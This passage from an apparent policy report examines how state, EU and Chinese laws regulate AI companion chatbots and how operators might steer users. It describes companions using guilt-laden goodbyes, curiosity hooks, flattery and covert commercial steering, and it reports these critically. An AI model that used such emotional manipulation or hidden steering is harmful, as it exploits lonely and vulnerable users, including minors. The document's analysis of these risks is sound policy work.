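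The auditor would also have to guess that they should count travel companies, and to have started collecting data before the change. If the operator steered only people who had been lonely for months, new test accounts might never trigger the steering. E-International Relations suggests watching for sudden changes in companions' sentiment across a whole service. That might catch something like the Grok episode, but not a change an operator made in small steps, as Character.AI did with its filters.

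Few cases of people being steered through companion chatbots have been documented, but this is weak evidence that such steering is rare, and it gives no reason to think it is common. Operators hold the prompts, the chat logs and the results of their own tests, and outsiders usually see them only through a leak, a lawsuit or a bankruptcy. Character.AI had been selling advertising alongside its characters for more than a year before it disclosed, in a court filing, how much of its income depended on ads.

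## What do laws and design rules do to limit these risks?

Most laws on AI companions require operators to disclose that the companion is artificial, respond when a user seems suicidal, and protect minors. They do much less to limit an operator's influence over adults. In most of the United States, the company that runs Juno could change Juno's personality overnight, or have it steer Dev towards a travel service the company owns, without breaking any rule written for companions.

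Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. According to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), the laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force and the other nine take effect in 2027. California and New York have since added stricter laws for minors, which the table includes.

| What the rule targets | Minors | Adults |
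|---|---|---|
| Disclosing that the companion is AI | All 12 states | All 12 states |
| Responding to a crisis | All 12 states | All 12 states |
| Tactics that keep users chatting | Most of the 12 states | Barely covered |
| Memory and stored chats | Detailed rules in California and New York | Mostly general privacy law |
| Influence over users' choices | California limits advertising and sales pitches | Mostly general consumer law |

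### Disclosure

Some states require operators to disclose once, at the start, that the user is talking to AI, and others require reminders during long chats. Washington also requires operators to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states forbid this only with minors. Several of the twelve laws restrict chatbots from posing as therapists, as do at least eight other laws that cover only mental health chatbots. In the EU, disclosure rules under the AI Act took effect in August 2026, according to *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026).

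Requiring operators to tell users that a companion is artificial corrects a mistake few users make. Only 1.3% of the posts in the Reddit study of AI partners treated the companion as fully human. Bennett School's *AI companions are breaking hearts. Policy hasn’t noticed* (2025) argues that knowing a companion is code doesn't change the experience, and Namvarpour and colleagues found that this knowledge didn't prevent guilt or grief in the posts they studied. Still, the rule puts little burden on operators, and Washington's version would stop characters from claiming to be human, as an Oscar Wilde character on Character.AI did.

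Disclosing who profits from a recommendation would address operators' influence over users more directly, but the evidence that it protects people is weak. In Salvi and colleagues' experiment with ebooks, a warning and "Sponsored" labels helped people spot the promoted books but only slightly reduced the share who chose one.

### Crisis response and the right to sue

California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 13 October 2025, forbids an operator to let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The law's text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires the protocol to include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must publish details of the protocol and, from 1 July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made.

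Colorado, Georgia and Oregon go further by requiring extra steps for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. These steps could matter because people often reveal distress gradually, and most of the models that Peart and colleagues tested rarely responded well to this. A protocol triggered only by an explicit statement would miss many of these people, and a count of referrals wouldn't show how many.

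Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation can sue the operator without waiting for a regulator to act. They can seek a court order to stop the violation, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that this right to sue has drawn attention because damages could be large. The amount depends partly on how courts count violations, which the law doesn't explain. If an operator failed to show an injured teenager 40 required reminders, the minimum award could be $1,000 or $40,000, depending on whether the missed reminders count as one violation or 40.

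An earlier, considerably stronger version of SB 243 banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Neither provision is in the final law, which James Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called "basically a Nothing Burger." Technology companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million in six months lobbying against this and related bills, according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*.

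SB 243's break reminder is a weaker protection than its crisis rules and right to sue. The law makes operators remind users they know are minors every three hours to take a break. Character.AI's active users average about two hours a day, so a typical user would rarely see the reminder.

### Minors

On the same day in October 2025, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred operators from offering minors any companion foreseeably capable of certain harms. In his veto message, which the California Legislature reproduces, he objected to a measure that would "effectively ban the use of the technology altogether" for children. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, then proposed a ballot measure with OpenAI. They dropped it after child-safety groups and others objected to its content and the process, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119*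 (2026).

California then passed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after the 16-year-old whose parents were the first to sue OpenAI over a death. The vote was 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly (California Senate, *A Victory for Children*). Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026 with other bills on children's internet use (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

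From July 2027, the law's default settings will limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day. They will also turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations, although children aged 16 and over may reopen stored chats. Only a parent can change the defaults, according to the enacted text published by CalMatters (2026). The daily limit applies to each operator's companions combined, so a teenager could switch to another company's app after two hours. There is also little evidence for choosing two hours. The loneliness trials mostly asked people to chat for 5 to 20 minutes a day, so they can't show where to set a limit.

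New York's law is stricter about what a companion says. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that operators may not provide to minors:

| Subject | Barred features |
|---|---|
| What the companion is | Suggesting it is human, alive or has human emotions; deceiving minors about being a machine; presenting outputs as its own opinions or emotional appeals |
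| The relationship | Implying a personal or professional relationship or a position of authority; flattery or sycophancy; raising the user's emotions unprompted; other simulated companionship that the attorney general identifies by regulation |
| Memory and engagement | Using personal or health matters learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session; putting engagement above safety guardrails |
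| Dangerous content | Promoting suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; encouraging secrecy or isolation, or discouraging the user from seeking help; sexual content |

The law covers almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, including general-purpose assistants. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, so the maximum penalty for 212 violations would about equal Character.AI's revenue for August 2026. The original bill also let individuals sue, according to BillTrack50 (2026), but only the attorney general can enforce the final version.

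California mostly requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful replies, while New York penalises the replies themselves. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, notes that an operator can defend itself in California by showing that its process was sound, but has no comparable defence in New York. Connecticut bars operators from offering minors companions that are foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions, an approach close to that of the California bill Governor Newsom vetoed.

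Companies have also set their own limits. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, and Mills reports that it introduced age checks using selfies in early 2026. OpenAI does not allow its version of ChatGPT for teenagers to suggest that it has feelings for them, and said in October 2025 that it would test new models for replies that encourage emotional reliance. Companies can introduce such rules faster than governments can pass laws, but they can also drop them just as quickly. Character.AI may soon have a new owner, which could change its rules.

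### Retention tactics

California's new law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. The measures must also cover requests for purchases that the companion presents as necessary to keep the relationship going. This happened to the woman in Chen and Hiniker's study who had to pay to win back her AI boyfriend, but the law wouldn't have protected her because she was an adult.

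Some of the goodbye tactics that De Freitas and colleagues tested would probably break both states' rules if a companion used them on a child. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is an emotional appeal that discourages the child from leaving. The tactic that kept people longest, in which the companion says it has one more thing to mention, is harder for the rules to cover because it expresses no feelings and doesn't ask the user to stay. It relies on curiosity and annoyed people less than guilt did, but lawmakers have mostly targeted guilt.

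China's rules, which took effect in July 2026, forbid services from inducing emotional dependence in users of any age. The draft that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 also required an easy way to leave and barred providers from obstructing users who tried to. A rule like that would protect adults as well as children from every tactic chatbots use to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye.

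In the United States, federal regulators have mostly gathered information. According to Mills, three organisations filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in January 2025 that accused Replika's maker, Luka, of fake testimonials and manipulative sales tactics. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they measure harm to children. The orders don't accuse the companies of breaking the law. Senator Steve Padilla, who co-wrote Adam's Law, says California is "filling the regulatory void" that Washington has left.

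### Data

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which runs Replika, €5 million in 2025. Mills reports that the authority found inadequate age checks, too little openness about the company's use of data, and no sufficient legal basis for processing emotional data. Regulators can therefore act against companion apps under ordinary privacy law, which also protects adults. But the fine came more than two years after the authority's first order against Replika.

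California will forbid operators to sell what a child tells a companion or to use personal information from the chat to target advertisements at the child. Operators may still target advertisements using the child's age, approximate location, device and any interest in goods or services that the child expresses during the session. So a teenager who mentions hiking boots could see an advertisement for boots, but the operator couldn't use her account of a break-up to target advertisements. The law doesn't give adults' chats this protection, including those in the pending sale of Character.AI.

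New York's twelve-hour limit on using personal information goes further and could keep a chatbot from using information that protects a child. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The chatbot might not be allowed to use the earlier conversation to warn her. California avoids this problem by exempting information needed for a child's safety from its limits on memory.

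### Influence over users' choices

Hardly any companion law deals with what users buy, believe or vote for. California requires operators to label advertisements shown to children and to take reasonable measures against chat advertising that breaks its data rules, but it exempts recommendations users explicitly request. New York's ban on personal opinions would stop a companion from telling a 15-year-old which election candidate it supports. It wouldn't clearly stop the companion from giving her a one-sided selection of facts. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, packing a conversation with facts was among the most effective ways to change opinions.

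The EU's AI Act has a broader rule that also protects adults. Since February 2025, it has banned systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. The Bennett School article argues that gaps in the Act leave companions insufficiently covered, for instance because its rules on emotion recognition cover only biometric data. That criticism gives too little weight to the ban on manipulation, but the threshold of significant harm also leaves a gap. If Juno pressured Dev into handing over his savings, the ban could apply. If Juno used the same pressure to sell him a weekend in Lisbon that he half wanted anyway, the ban would be very unlikely to apply, even if the operator sold a million trips that way.

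China's December 2025 draft rules came closer to addressing operators' leverage over users by prohibiting the use of algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. But this clause would not restrain the state, which can order changes to companions and so could use them to manipulate people.

### What design changes could do about leverage

Lange proposes three principles for operators. They shouldn't let a companion make commitments that they, the operators, aren't willing to keep. They should separate their commercial interests from their power to change the companion, and they should either provide the continuity it implies or help users when it ends. Lange accepts that these measures would reduce the problem but not remove it, because operators would still have the power to change the companion.

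The easiest change is to let users leave without guilt, as Flourish already does. This would remove one way of keeping users but leave most of the operator's influence, because users can still trust a companion that says goodbye politely. Making the companion less warm isn't a reliable remedy either, since people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became most attached to a moderately warm chatbot.

Namvarpour and colleagues recommend letting users control a companion's memories and take them with them. Deleting memories would limit what an operator knows about a user's weak moments, but only if they are really deleted, and Miranda Bogen's tests found that sometimes they weren't. Exporting memories would make it easier to leave, which could discourage an operator from treating users badly. These measures would probably have a modest effect, because personal details added little to political persuasion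 in experiments, and some attached users don't want a copy of their companion on another service.

If operators had to give notice before changing a persona, it would be harder for them to make gradual, unannounced changes like Character.AI's filters. Lange also wants users to be able to opt out of changes for a time. But when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, an opt-out could have left some users with a chatbot that encouraged impulsive decisions. A sensible rule would let operators make urgent safety fixes immediately and explain them afterwards. Notice also doesn't prevent grief, as the protests over GPT-4o's retirement showed.

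An independent audit of hidden instructions is probably the most useful check on deliberate steering. An outsider might need hundreds of thousands of conversations to detect subtle steering, while an auditor who can read the system prompt might find the instruction in minutes. Reading the prompt wouldn't reveal steering that the operator had trained into the model, so the auditor would also need training records and the results of internal tests.

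California's new audits partly achieve this. The auditor must be independent of the operator, receives all reasonably necessary documents, and certifies the results under penalty of perjury. But the audits cover only child safety. Existing companions don't need one until 2029, then every two years, or sooner if a substantial change raises the risk to children. An operator can edit a system prompt in minutes, so a check every two years would need a reliable log of every version in between. The June draft required annual audits and full reports to the attorney general, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. The final law requires only a summary, though the attorney general can request the full report for cause.

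A duty of loyalty would require the operator to put the user's interests first, as lawyers must with their clients. Lange draws a similar comparison with financial regulation, and suggests independent review of updates and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. Of these remedies, only the duty of loyalty directly addresses steering by omission. If Juno never suggested that Dev call a friend because the operator earned more from weekend breaks, the operator would have breached its duty, even though no label or privacy setting would have helped Dev. Proving the breach would be difficult without access to internal records, so enforcement would depend on audits. The duty might also rule out advertising inside a companion's replies. There is no direct evidence yet of how it would work for companions.

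Running a model on the user's own computer removes the operator. According to *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026), New York's law doesn't expressly ban private use of local AI, though someone who offers a self-hosted companion to the public could count as an operator. A local companion can't receive a secret update, but it may have no crisis protocol, and whoever trained the model has still shaped its behavior. Local companions suit cautious adults with technical skills, who probably aren't the people most at risk.

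### Objections to the rules

To protect minors, operators have to find out which users are adults. In New York, they may offer the twelve features only to users whose age they have checked, so adults who want an affectionate companion will have to prove their age by more than ticking a box. Operators must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and must delete the information afterwards. California lets operators use an age signal from the user's device or app store, or skip the check and apply many of the child protections to everyone.

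Age checks also make mistakes. Suppose a service has a million users, of whom 10% are minors. OpenAI's system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. If a similar system also mistook 5% of adults for minors, a figure invented for this example, then

$$\text{minors treated as adults} = 100{,}000 \times 0.12 = 12{,}000$$

$$\text{adults treated as minors} = 900{,}000 \times 0.05 = 45{,}000$$

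About a third of the people the system classed as minors would be adults. Most could correct the error by proving their age another way, but someone who values a companion's privacy might prefer to stop using the companion.

A stronger objection is that New York's law is vague. It doesn't define flattery, and Popular AI notes that an earlier draft covered only flattery that took priority over the user's safety. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether a chatbot could tell a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that". California's wording, which targets praise "disproportionate to the context", is also imprecise but allows for ordinary encouragement. The concern behind both rules is reasonable. The Assembly committee cites a Stanford study in which a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts.

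New York's law also applies to features that produce a barred reply "at any point", which may mean that one bad reply is enough. Language models are partly random, so no operator can guarantee that a model will never break a rule. If a companion sent a million replies a day to minors and users of unknown age, and one in 10,000 broke a rule, that would be 100 possible violations and up to $2.5 million in penalties a day. The attorney general is unlikely to ask for that much, but a cautious company might still block young users or remove useful features. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version covered tutoring, accessibility and coding tools. The final law exempts some tools for research, technical help and customer service, but only if they can't respond on other topics.

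Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, says the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. The ban on presenting opinions seems especially open to challenge, because it restricts what a chatbot says even when a user asks. Courts haven't settled whether the Constitution protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, a federal judge in a case against Character.AI said she wasn't prepared to treat its output as speech at that stage. Rules on memory, time limits and audits restrict speech less directly and would probably be easier to defend.

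Strict rules could take support away from people who benefit from it. New York bars chatbots used by minors from implying any personal relationship, which comes close to banning AI companions for under-18s. Trials suggest that without companions the average user would lose some brief relief and little lasting benefit, but the participants were mostly adults. Some of the teenagers whose posts Namvarpour and colleagues studied had used companions to understand their gender or practise difficult conversations.

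The New York rules might also make it harder to help a teenager in danger. They bar a companion chatbot from bringing up the user's emotions except to directly answer a prompt, and from using anything about the user's mental health from a previous session. If a girl tells her chatbot on Monday that she has stopped eating lunch and on Thursday that she has given away her favourite clothes, a strict reading of the law would prevent it from connecting the two or asking what was wrong, as a friend would.
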